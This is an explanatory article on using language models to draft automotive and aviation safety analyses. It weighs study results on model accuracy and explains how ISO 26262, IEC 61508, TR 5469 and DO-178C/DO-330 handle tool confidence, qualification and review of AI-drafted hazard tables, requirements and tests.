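Some researchers tested a model on the notation used in safety cases, for example by asking what elements a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and answering correctly doesn't show that the model can judge whether a product is safe.

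In six studies, researchers tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written. One group took 58 statements from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and asked a model for reasons to doubt them. Human assessors then compared its answers with an existing list of doubts. The researchers reported that the model had "completely identified" more than half of the doubts on that list.

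The model may have seen the answers in training, and Graydon and Lehman object that such examples may not be worth reproducing anyway. Most are small cases from academic papers that leave out much of what a real aircraft project has to cover. Some researchers also marked models down for producing the wrong number of doubts, although nobody knows the right number. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

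Their survey dates from May 2025 and covers only safety cases, so it doesn't settle whether models can write hazard tables. But the same objection applies to some of the work on hazards. Iyenghar reports that ChatGPT's risk analyses agreed completely with the existing ones for all four machines, but only after an expert gave feedback and ChatGPT tried again. The original Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its questioners. Similarly, if an expert keeps correcting a draft until it is right, the final agreement is better evidence of the expert's ability than of the model's.

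### Errors that do less harm

Some uses of language models in safety work don't put false statements into a safety case. Viger and colleagues have used models to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. If a model produces a false defeater, an engineer wastes time on a problem that doesn't exist, but the error doesn't make anyone overconfident in the product.

Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had written for this project. About 5 per cent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair, and about half specified what was wrong, where and why. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to them.

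If engineers keep only 32 per cent of an AI's suggestions, that rate would be terrible for a finished hazard table. It may be quite good for a list of questions, because an engineer can ignore the bad ones and a single good one might reveal a flaw in the design.

The risk is different again when engineers use a model to find which parts of a safety case to update after a design change. An irrelevant suggestion does little harm, but if the model misses an affected claim, that claim may stay in the safety case after it has stopped being true. Viger's group has therefore developed a framework for weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately. It uses the bow-tie diagram, in which safety engineers draw the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other.

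AI-generated defeaters can also do harm if engineers stop looking for their own. Viger recommends using the tool in addition to manual work, and the practitioners found it especially useful as a check after making their own first attempt.

### People make mistakes, and models improve

A defender of AI drafting could accept these results and reply that engineers also write bad hazard tables. Bloomfield, who has long experience of safety cases, says that people struggle to produce good ones. In the study with eight practitioners, about 30 per cent of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23 per cent came only from people.

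Graydon and Lehman argue that human error alone isn't a reason to automate. Checking a model's draft is a different job from writing the table, and engineers may be worse at it. The fair comparison is between engineers who use a model and engineers who don't, including those with simpler help, such as a checklist of common doubts.

SAFARI doesn't provide this comparison because it uses the engineers' ratings as the answer key, so they count as correct by definition. Two engineers reviewed each row before it went into the collection and agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time, which is far better than the models did. But they were reviewing existing ratings. An engineer rating the row from the same eleven facts, without having been in the workshop, would probably match the answer key less often, though nobody knows by how much.

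Another objection is that models have improved, and the older results do look dated. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried STPA with ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity system, and concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention. The slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) describe a test in which ChatGPT was given the STPA handbook and asked to list hazards for a satellite. Its list included entries such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction". None of the entries followed the handbook, because in STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, and a broken part is only a possible cause.

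Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, still found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to build on their own earlier answers when working through STPA alone. The newer models in SAFARI were good at naming the people at risk. But these researchers used different tasks and judges, so their results don't form a trend. To measure progress, someone would have to give old and new models the same unpublished task and have the same experts mark the results.

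Within SAFARI, larger models did not always do better. With example rows in the prompt, DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 0.259 for ASIL, while the larger V4-Pro scored 0.208. Qwen's 122-billion-parameter model also did slightly better than its 397-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it rates hazards. They don't rule out large gains from later models, or from training a model on a company's own past HARAs, which Wu and colleagues did not try.

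In the tasks researchers have tested, AI drafts therefore do contain errors that matter, most clearly in risk ratings. It is still unknown whether current models make more of these errors than engineers do. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it. To make that case for hazard tables, researchers would need to give engineers and models the same unfamiliar product and have experts mark both sets of tables without knowing who wrote which.

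## How ISO 26262 treats the output of a tool

ISO 26262 covers fallible software tools in Part 8, clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools". For example, a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip, can translate a line wrongly, and a test program can report a pass when the brake has slipped. A language model that drafts HARA rows is also a software tool, so a car company can put it through the procedure in clause 11.

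*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes two ways to keep a tool's errors out of a product. Engineers can check what the tool produces, or they can use a qualified tool. Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a tool for a stated use without fully checking its output. Clause 11 gives a procedure for working out whether a tool needs qualification.

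### Tool confidence levels

The engineers first write down how they will use the tool. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* lists what they need to settle, including the tool's identity and configuration, the use case, the environment it runs in and the highest ASIL involved. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that the result applies only to that use. A language model may need no further attention if it fixes the page numbers in a report, but it does if it rates hazards.

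The engineers then rate the tool impact (TI). They choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce a safety-related error nor fail to detect one. Otherwise, they choose TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that something in the process would prevent the tool from malfunctioning or catch its wrong output. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 covers everything else.

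The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL), which itemis' *Tool Qualification* sets out as follows:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) needs no qualification, but one at TCL2 or TCL3 does. The level indicates how much confidence is required in the tool, not how much has been established, so TCL3 is the most demanding.

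ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a tool, and a company can use one or several. The table, taken from slides by Pappler of the testing company TÜV SÜD, shows how strongly the 2011 edition recommends each method for a TCL3 tool. One plus sign means "recommended" and two mean "highly recommended".

| Method | What the company has to show | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | The tool has a documented record of relevant use | ++ | + |
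| Evaluation of the development process | The tool's maker followed a sound process | ++ | + |
| Validation | Tests show that the tool meets the requirements of the intended use | + | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | The maker built the tool under a safety standard | + | ++ |

For the lower ASILs, the standard favours evidence about the tool's history and its maker, while for ASIL C and D it favours testing the tool directly or building it to a safety standard. A separate table lists the same four methods for TCL2.

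The company that uses the tool is fully responsible for qualifying it. The supplier can help by supplying a qualification kit, which might contain a description of the tool's functions, a list of its error messages and test reports.

### The parking-brake model, classified twice

The model that proposed a controllability rating of C2 for the parking brake has a tool impact level of TI2, because accepting that rating would have put the brake at ASIL C instead of ASIL D.

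Under ISO 26262, tool impact is about what a wrong output could do, and tool error detection is about the chance that someone catches it. If a model only makes suggestions and an engineer decides whether to use them, the engineer's review counts towards tool error detection and doesn't justify claiming TI1. A team that used the review to justify TI1 would never have to explain how good the review was.

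The TD rating depends on whether and how someone checks the row. Suppose an engineer who knows the brake thinks through who might be in or near the car before looking at the model's rating. The team can then reasonably claim high confidence that the engineer would notice the empty seat. That gives TD1 and therefore TCL1, so the company may use the model without qualifying it.

If the engineer instead skims 300 rows and confirms only that each set of ratings adds up to the stated ASIL, the C2 row passes. The model and the row are the same as before, but this review is TD3, so the model is TCL3 and the company would have to qualify it.

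TCL1 therefore does not mean that the model is good. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, says engineers shouldn't rely on a TCL1 tool to be correct and have to check everything it produces. It adds that slow checking can cost more than qualifying the tool. Companies often want all their tools at TCL1 anyway. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls this a common misconception about the clause.

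### What the team has to argue about the review

A team that claims TD1 for an unqualified language model is claiming that its own reviewers are very likely to catch the model's errors. It has to support that claim like any other in the safety case, because the review is the only justification for using the model's output.

Validas recommends listing the errors that a tool could make and linking each one to a measure that would catch it. The four kinds of error in AI-drafted safety analyses could be a starting point for a HARA drafter:

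| Error in the draft | Too weak for TD1 | Could support TD1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rating | Adding up the three ratings | Rating the situation from the design before seeing the model's answer |
| Wrong entry | Comparing the wording with an old HARA | Tracing how the malfunction would cause this accident in this vehicle |
| Invented source or dependency | Judging whether it sounds plausible | Looking it up in the specification |
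| Omission | Reading the rows in the draft | Listing hazards and situations separately, then comparing the lists |

If the review would miss omissions, the team can't justify claiming TD1 for a model that both proposes and rates hazards. The team could instead have engineers list the situations and use the model only to rate them.

In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) describe a chain of six prompts that has GPT-4 turn the description of a driving function into a finished hazard table without human intervention. They tested it on a function that steers a car around obstacles because few documents about it were public, so the model was less likely to have seen the answer. GPT-4 listed malfunctions, made up 20 road layouts, expanded them into hazardous events, rated the severity and wrote safety goals. Finally, it sorted the events into four groups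 and picked the five most representative from each.

An engineer who reviewed only those 20 events could not catch a mistake in the others or notice that a rare but serious event had been left out. Nouri and colleagues, some of whom work at Volvo Cars, call the table a "version zero" for engineers to correct, and write that anyone using such tools in safety-critical work should pay attention to confidence in software tools. But only members of the research team evaluated the tables.

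ISO 26262 already requires a review of the HARA, and it grades how separate the reviewer must be from the authors on a scale from I0 to I3. A team can reasonably count this review towards TD1 only if the reviewer would catch the mistakes a model makes. A reviewer used to checking colleagues' tables may look only for the kinds of mistakes colleagues make.

Another difficulty is that the tool confidence level doesn't depend on how often the tool is wrong. TI depends on whether an error is possible, and TD on whether someone would catch it. A tool that makes one error in 10,000 rows and a tool that makes one in seven get the same level if the same review follows. But the number of wrong rows that get past the review is roughly

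rows × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 rows that deserve ASIL A, B or C, and the review catches 95 per cent of those it wrongly rates QM. If the tool makes this error once in 10,000 rows, the expected number of wrong rows left after review is 0.005. Wu and colleagues found that language models made this error in 14.9 per cent of such rows in SAFARI, which would leave about seven. To reduce that to 0.005, the reviewers could miss only about one wrong row in 30,000.

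The 95 per cent is invented, but the comparison holds for any figure. A review that justifies "high confidence" for a reliable conventional tool may be too weak for a language model. The definitions of TD1 to TD3 don't include a percentage, so the team has to decide what "high" means and defend its choice.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A company might prefer to qualify the model so that engineers could check its output less. It would first have to decide which ASIL to qualify the model for, but if the model drafts the HARA, its output helps to set the ASIL. If the model wrongly rates a hazard ASIL B and the company then chooses a qualification method suited to ASIL B, the model's error has lowered the standard of proof that the model must meet. To avoid this, the company would have to assume ASIL D for any tool that drafts a HARA.

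**Increased confidence from use.** A company can keep one version of a compiler for years, but the provider of an online model may change or withdraw the model at any time. Engineers also change their prompts. When GPT-4 made a mistake, Nouri and colleagues asked it why and used the answer to improve the prompt. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but each change makes the earlier record of use less relevant. Siemens' *Confidence in the Use of Software Tools per ISO 26262*, which promotes a qualification kit, warns that changes to a workflow mean repeating the qualification.

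The tool's record is also less reliable than a compiler's, because a wrong C2 rating counts as a success if nobody notices it, while a compiler error may show up when the program crashes.

**Evaluation of the development process.** The maker of a compiler can specify what it should do, and an assessor can trace each requirement to the code and tests. A language model gets most of its behaviour from training data. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, similarly says that machine learning developers in general work less from specifications and more from observed data. An assessor could confirm that an AI company had trained its model carefully and still learn very little about how the model rates parking brake hazards.

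Validation looks more promising because it doesn't require knowing how the tool works inside. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a conventional case, in which researchers used an existing tool to look for violations in an automated driving system. They treated the tool as a black box and chose to qualify it with a set of test cases.

For a tool that drafts HARAs, the test cases would be hazardous situations with known ratings. SAFARI is close to this and is the most suitable test available, but even the best result there matched the engineers' ASIL in only just over half of the rows, which a company could hardly accept as a pass. The accuracy of these models is therefore a more basic problem than finding a suitable test.

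Even a much better score would not be enough, because all the SAFARI test rows concern unintended drive force, so they provide little evidence of how well a model rates a brake that releases by itself. TR 5469 lists limited test coverage among the problems in verifying AI, along with the lack of a specification written in advance and the technology's unpredictability.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an engineer can ask the same question twice and get C2 once and C3 the next time. A company can reduce this variation by fixing the model's version and settings, but the model could still repeat a wrong answer, such as C2 for an empty car, every time. In discussing conventional tools, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cautions that repeatable output is not validation, and that validation evidence is not by itself formal qualification.

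**Development to a safety standard.** A company can't apply this method to a general-purpose model that someone else has already trained. According to Pappler's slides, no safety standard fully applies even to conventional tools, so the maker selects the relevant requirements from one. An AI company that wanted to do this for its next model would have few requirements to select from because, according to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

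These problems are smaller for a narrow tool whose task can be specified. Hammad and colleagues' AUTOSAR assistant, for example, is meant to list every documented dependency of a software module. A company could freeze the language model inside it, test the whole assistant against the specifications and keep the ordinary software that checks the answers. The company would then be qualifying the system around the model more than the model itself, and some researchers argue for qualifying whole workflows this way.

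### Does the clause fit language models at all?

One could object that clause 11 is the wrong procedure because it is meant for tools whose functions can be specified. If a compiler's output behaves differently from the source code, the compiler has malfunctioned. It is less clear that a language model has malfunctioned when it rates an empty car C2, because it produced plausible text in response to a prompt, as it was designed to do. On this view, giving the model a tool confidence level only makes the process look rigorous.

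Validas disagrees, and argues that companies can apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI tools used to develop and verify systems. It has a commercial interest in this, and its examples are easier cases than a HARA drafter. One is a program that calculates how accurate a neural network is. Engineers can check the program's answer for any test case using the exact formula for accuracy, but they have no such formula for controllability.

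Only the qualification half of the clause depends on a specification, because the company has to show that the tool does what it should. That half does not work for a language model, but the team can still choose a tool impact (TI) and a tool error detection (TD) level. To do so, it has to know what a harmful output would look like and whether someone would catch it. A controllability rating of C2 for an empty car is harmful whether or not anyone calls it a malfunction. The clause therefore still applies to a language model, but the only practical result is TCL1, the confidence level that requires no qualification, and a team can reach it only through a check that it can defend. The rule for AI drafts is similar but also requires a label and a named approver.

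But a team may not be able to claim TCL1 either. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warned that errors from machine-learning tools are hard to detect by other means, and that several such tools might end up at TCL2 or TCL3. The warning was about software for building and testing neural networks, and it predates today's drafting assistants. Still, a team might have only medium confidence that its reviewers would catch a model's errors. The model would then be TCL2 and need a qualification that the team probably can't provide.

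Such a team would have to improve the review or stop using the model to draft rows. It could still write the HARA by hand and then ask the model what might be missing. That use is easier to justify as TI1, provided that the engineers don't search less carefully because they expect the model to help.

Thomas and Wagner suggest instead sorting uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable the resulting artifacts are. Impact and observability look similar to TI and TD, but clause 11 has no separate rating for autonomy. Such a rating would distinguish the six-prompt chain, which runs from start to finish unattended, from an assistant like LASAR, where engineers step in along the way. Clause 11 can reflect this difference only through its effect on the chance of catching an error.

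### Tool classes in IEC 61508

Makers of industrial machinery and process plants often work to IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 developed. IEC 61508 also has three categories of tool, as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* notes, but they work differently from those in ISO 26262.

Class T1 is for tools whose output can't contribute, directly or indirectly, to the safety system's executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so an error in one could hide a defect in the code but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to the code, directly or indirectly.

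A model that writes test scripts for the parking brake fits T2, because a bad script can cause a test to miss a slipping brake but can't make the brake slip.

A tool that drafts hazard analyses is harder to classify. It seems to fit T1, the class with the lightest demands, because the standard's examples of T1 include tools that support work on requirements without generating code. But engineers derive requirements from the hazard table and then write code to meet them, so the tool's output contributes indirectly to the code, which suggests T3. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and a general-purpose language model has no specification for rating hazards.

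Neither answer is satisfactory, because T3 requires something the company can't supply, and T1 puts a model that can wrongly lower a safety integrity level in the same class as a text editor. The class depends on what the tool's output contributes to, not on whether anyone checks it, so a careful review can't move a tool from T3 to T1 as it can from TCL3 to TCL1. A team that settles on T1 should still review the draft as if the tool were in a higher class, because the classification doesn't change the risk from a wrong row.

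### Standards for AI as a development tool

TR 5469 deals mainly with AI inside products, but it also covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. According to Validas's summary, levels A1 and A2 are for AI that is part of the product, and B1 and B2 are for AI used during development. At B1 the AI makes decisions automatically, and at B2 it assists engineers, which Validas considers one level less critical.

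On that description, LASAR would be B2, because engineers approve the ratings. A company that copied GPT-4's table into its safety documents without reading it would be using AI at B1. An approval button alone doesn't determine the level, because the model's output still determines the result if an engineer accepts every suggestion.

TR 5469 has limits as a guide to AI drafting. It is a technical report, so it doesn't set requirements. It also concentrates on protective functions, such as a guard that stops a machine when someone comes too close, and offers no method for AI used to make a design inherently safe or to inform users. Engineers do hazard analysis before any of this, to find out what protection a product needs, so an AI tool that drafts a HARA is at the edge of the report's scope.

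ISO and IEC are working on a more demanding series, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 contains requirements and covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance. The British standards body BSI reports that Part 3 will contain examples and that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

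The part of ISO 22440 most relevant to AI drafting is probably an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, highlights it as Appendix C. Such an appendix could clarify whether a company can ever qualify a general-purpose model, or whether checking the output is the only acceptable route. But the June 2026 slides still describe ISO 22440 as a draft, and the comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had closed only that April.

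Clause 11 is also under revision, but the published version is still the one in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018). ISO closed comments on a working draft for the third edition on 3 March 2026 and has scheduled a 12-week ballot on the next draft, starting on 14 October 2026. The draft still covers confidence in the use of software tools. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected publication year and listed AI among the topics that needed updates.

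ISO's draft of Part 6 exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. Engineers who use a language model on one of those systems may therefore work with the 2018 clause for years.

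## How DO-178C treats the output of a tool

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a company doesn't have to qualify a language model, however unreliable it is, if the company shows that someone verified the model's output in the way the standard specifies. A car company that wants to use an unqualified model instead has to judge how likely its engineers are to catch the model's errors.

### How authorities approve aircraft software

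Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify it. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. It approves software as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment the software runs in.

RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) both recognise DO-178C as an acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, but not the only way. A company may use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

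DO-178C consists largely of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show a company had met them. One objective is that the source code conforms to the project's coding standard. An engineer can check this by reading the code, and the company keeps the result of the review.

The objectives depend on the software level. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the level reflects the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none. At level D, the design data for the certified product doesn't include the source code.

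Companies record all this work in "life-cycle data", which includes plans, requirements, code, tests and review results. EASA receives a minimum set of these documents and can ask for the rest. If the FAA chooses not to take part in this exchange, which it may do, the company can treat the objectives for dealing with the authority as met once it has produced the required documents. An official may therefore never read a particular requirement or test case, so the company's own engineers have to find any error in it.

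### When a tool needs qualification

In aviation, qualifying a tool means obtaining "certification credit" for it on a specific airborne system. This credit means the authority accepts the use of the tool as a way of meeting an objective.

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output as section 6 specifies. That verification takes more than a quick look at a draft. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists what section 6 covers, including reviews of requirements, architecture and source code, tests based on the requirements, and reviews of the tests themselves.

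The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from an RTCA and EUROCAE user group, works through the possible cases:

- If the company doesn't use the tool to show that it has met an objective, it doesn't need to qualify the tool.
- If the tool could put an error into the software, for example by writing requirements or code, the company can avoid qualification by verifying the output independently of the tool.
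- If the tool could only miss an error, the company can avoid qualification by independently verifying its output, which includes confirming the activity that the tool replaced.
- In all other cases, the company has to qualify the tool.

If a tool that could miss an error reports "no problems found", someone has to confirm that there were no problems, not just read the report. This may take as long as doing the check without the tool. A company therefore saves much less time by using an unqualified tool to check documents than by using one to draft them.

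A compiler produces the code that runs on the aircraft, so an error in the compiler could be serious. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that companies don't typically need to qualify it, because system and software tests verify its output.

According to the FAA guide, DO-178C added a requirement that developers assess the known problems and limitations of their tools, including unqualified ones, and address any that could harm the airborne software. For a language model, these problems would include the omissions and invented dependencies that researchers have found in AI-drafted safety analyses.

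### The three criteria and five qualification levels

If nobody verifies the output, the company has to determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 (least demanding). It depends on the software level and on which of three criteria applies. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the criteria in full, and in simpler terms they are:

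- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the company also uses its output to justify cutting back other verification, or development work that could affect the software.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the company doesn't use it to justify cutting back anything else.

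| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a tool analyses source code and reports that no calculation can divide by zero. If the company uses the report only to replace a manual check for that error, criterion 3 applies. If it also drops the tests that use zero as an input, criterion 2 applies.

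*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains this distinction. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which Pothon calls "filters", so that one can catch what another misses. If a company uses a tool to justify removing a filter, an error in the tool becomes more dangerous, so at levels A and B the company has to qualify the tool more rigorously.

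### What DO-330 requires

DO-178C determines the tool qualification level (TQL), and a separate document, DO-330, sets out what the company then has to do. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, and says that most tools are TQL-5.

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user writes "tool operational requirements", which describe what the project needs the tool to do, then installs the tool where engineers will work with it and shows through reviews and tests that it meets those needs. At every level, someone also has to analyse the tool's known problems.

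At TQL-5, a company can do all of this without any information from the tool's developer. At TQL-4 and above, Pothon explains, the tool needs its own requirements that describe everything it can do, and verification that it meets them. If the tool has functions that the user didn't ask for, an analysis must show that they don't interfere with the ones the user did ask for. If the developer of a commercial tool doesn't supply the necessary data, DO-330 allows the user to add it. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says that testing at the most demanding levels is almost as rigorous as it is for level A software.

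A general-purpose language model has no such complete description, which seems to rule out TQL-1 to TQL-4 for now. The lack of a complete description is also an obstacle to qualifying a model under ISO 26262.

TQL-5 is less clear-cut because it allows a tool to be tested as a black box, which suits a system whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. A company could fix the model's version, give it a narrow task such as flagging every timing requirement that lacks a tolerance, and then test it on requirements with known defects.

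The hard part is showing that the results also hold for other requirements. A conventional checker applies the same rule each time, so a few well-chosen tests show a lot about how it will behave. A language model might flag a missing tolerance in one sentence and overlook it in another that means the same thing. Any change to the tool also requires an analysis of what the company must verify again.

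DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, so engineers don't necessarily have to verify a model's output by hand. Pothon lists several conditions for this, including that the qualified tool covers all the verification objectives for that output and that a single error can't affect both tools. Two programs built on the same software library might fail that last condition.

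### Three uses of a language model on level A software

Suppose a company is developing level A software for an aircraft's wheel brakes and wants to use a language model in one of three ways.

| What the model does | What people do | Must the company qualify it? | Level if nobody verifies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts source code | Verify the code fully | No | Criterion 1, TQL-1 |
| Drafts test cases | Review every test case | No | Criterion 3, TQL-5 |
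| Reviews requirements | Rely on the model's report | Yes | Criterion 3, TQL-5, or criterion 2, TQL-4 |

A model that drafts code could insert an error into the software, so it falls under criterion 1. But engineers review its code against the requirements and the coding standard, and test it as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, so the company doesn't need to qualify the model. The company saves time on writing the code but not on verifying it.

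The verification has to be independent of the tool. If the same model drafts the code, writes the tests and reviews both, it could make the same error in interpreting a requirement each time, and the code would pass its tests and review despite the error.

If the company skipped the code review, it would have to qualify the model at TQL-1. Companies qualify some conventional programs that generate code from diagrams, so that engineers don't have to compare the code with the diagram. Pothon explains that the requirements for such a program define every rule for turning a diagram into code, and that qualification shows the rules are right and the program follows them. A language model has no such list of rules to check.

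A model can also be used to draft test cases. Test cases aren't part of the airborne software, so a bad one can't insert an error into it, but it can fail to reveal an error. Section 6 of DO-178C already requires a review of test cases, and the company doesn't need to qualify the model if engineers carry out that review.

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a presentation on space software, gives an example of an error those engineers need to catch. An engineer uses a language model to generate a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test should compare the function's answer with a value worked out separately, but it gets the expected value by calling the same function again. If the function is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer twice and the test passes.

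Running this test wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would measuring code coverage, because the test does exercise the function. A reviewer would have to ask where the expected value came from.

If nobody reviewed the test cases, the company would have to qualify the model under criterion 3. Pothon gives a similar example of a criterion 3 tool, a program that turns test cases into step-by-step test procedures. The company claims credit for only one objective, that the procedures are correct.

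A company that replaces a requirements review with a model has to qualify the model, because section 6 requires that review and nobody verifies the model's findings. If the company claims credit only for the requirements review, criterion 3 applies and the level is TQL-5. If it also reduces later testing based on the model's findings that the requirements are sound, criterion 2 applies and the level is TQL-4.

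TQL-5 seems lenient for this use. Engineers derive their tests from the requirements, so if a requirement gives the wrong speed for releasing the brakes and the code follows it, a test based on that requirement will pass. This weakens the argument that a low level is enough because other layers of verification remain. A tool that checks code against the coding standard gets the same level, though a breach it missed would probably do less harm.

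The model might also rewrite the requirements it criticises. The Forum for Aeronautical Software includes requirements among the outputs of criterion 1 tools, so the company would have to either qualify the model to TQL-1 or have people verify the new wording. It would be simpler for engineers to do the required review themselves and use the model as an extra check. The company would then claim no credit for the model, so it wouldn't need to qualify it.

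### The hazard analysis that sets the software level

Section 12.2 applies only to processes in DO-178C, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts an aircraft's hazard analysis. Engineers analyse the hazards in a separate safety process, which determines the software level. Holloway and Graydon, who wrote out the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case, observe that the standard relies fundamentally on that process and on the system requirements.

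Two guidelines from SAE International, both revised in 2023, describe this earlier work. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Under it, engineers define the functions, assign each a development assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, check that the requirements are correct and complete, and later verify that the system meets them.

The safety assessment described in ARP4761A starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list how each function could fail in each phase of flight and classify the effects, from no safety effect to catastrophic. They then use methods such as fault trees to work out what the design must achieve, and look for single causes that could disable several parts meant to be independent. Finally, they confirm that the finished design meets the safety requirements.

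A model could make a mistake here like the one in the parking-brake row. It might classify the loss of wheel braking on landing as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", because it assumes that a warning gives the crew time to choose a longer runway. But if the brakes can fail without a warning, the crew may find out only after touching down, and "catastrophic" may be the right class. In the simplest case, the software would then be level B when it should be level A. Even if the company met every DO-178C objective for level B, the software would have had less scrutiny than the hazard requires.

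If the company used a code generator without verifying its output, the error would also lead it to qualify the generator at TQL-2 instead of TQL-1. Nothing in DO-178C would catch the mistake, so the check on requirements and assumptions under ARP4754B has to catch it.

### Tracing AI drafts

Seres argues that qualifying a language model under DO-330 is not currently feasible, so a project has to use it as an unqualified tool and show that it did so properly. He recommends that companies trace all AI-generated data and record whether someone has reviewed it. He warns that without this record, a project has no clear way to tell AI-created artifacts from human ones.

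He also wants projects to declare language models in their software assurance plans. For each task, he wants them to check the material given to the model, because a model may miss important details in a very long input. His company, Astra Labs, offers a tool for this kind of work, so it stands to gain if others follow his advice.

DO-178C makes a label mostly unnecessary for level A software, because it shouldn't matter who wrote the requirements and code if engineers verify every line in full. But the objectives are lighter at lower levels, and some drafts may get little or no review. With a label, reviewers would also know to look for mistakes that a colleague would be unlikely to make, such as a test that compares a function with itself.

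### Statements from EASA and the FAA

In a 2026 discussion paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA takes a position close to section 12.2. It says that people who rely on a tool in a safety-related activity without verifying its output should qualify the tool to a level that reflects the risk. This principle could also apply to a model that drafts a functional hazard assessment, because "safety-related activity" is broader than the software processes in DO-178C. But the paper offers reference points for other authorities and doesn't set binding requirements.

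EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI doesn't settle the matter either. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers systems based on supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) sets an interim policy for generative AI within the agency. FAA staff have to request the software, and the agency tracks how its offices use AI. The policy doesn't cover what a manufacturer should do with an AI-drafted requirement or test.

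Companies are already developing products for this work. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the finalists for an award at an EASA conference included Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance. Being a finalist doesn't mean that EASA has approved the tool's output. Until the authorities issue something more specific, a manufacturer can rely on section 12.2 for software documents but has less guidance for the hazard analysis.

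### Verified output or a likely catch

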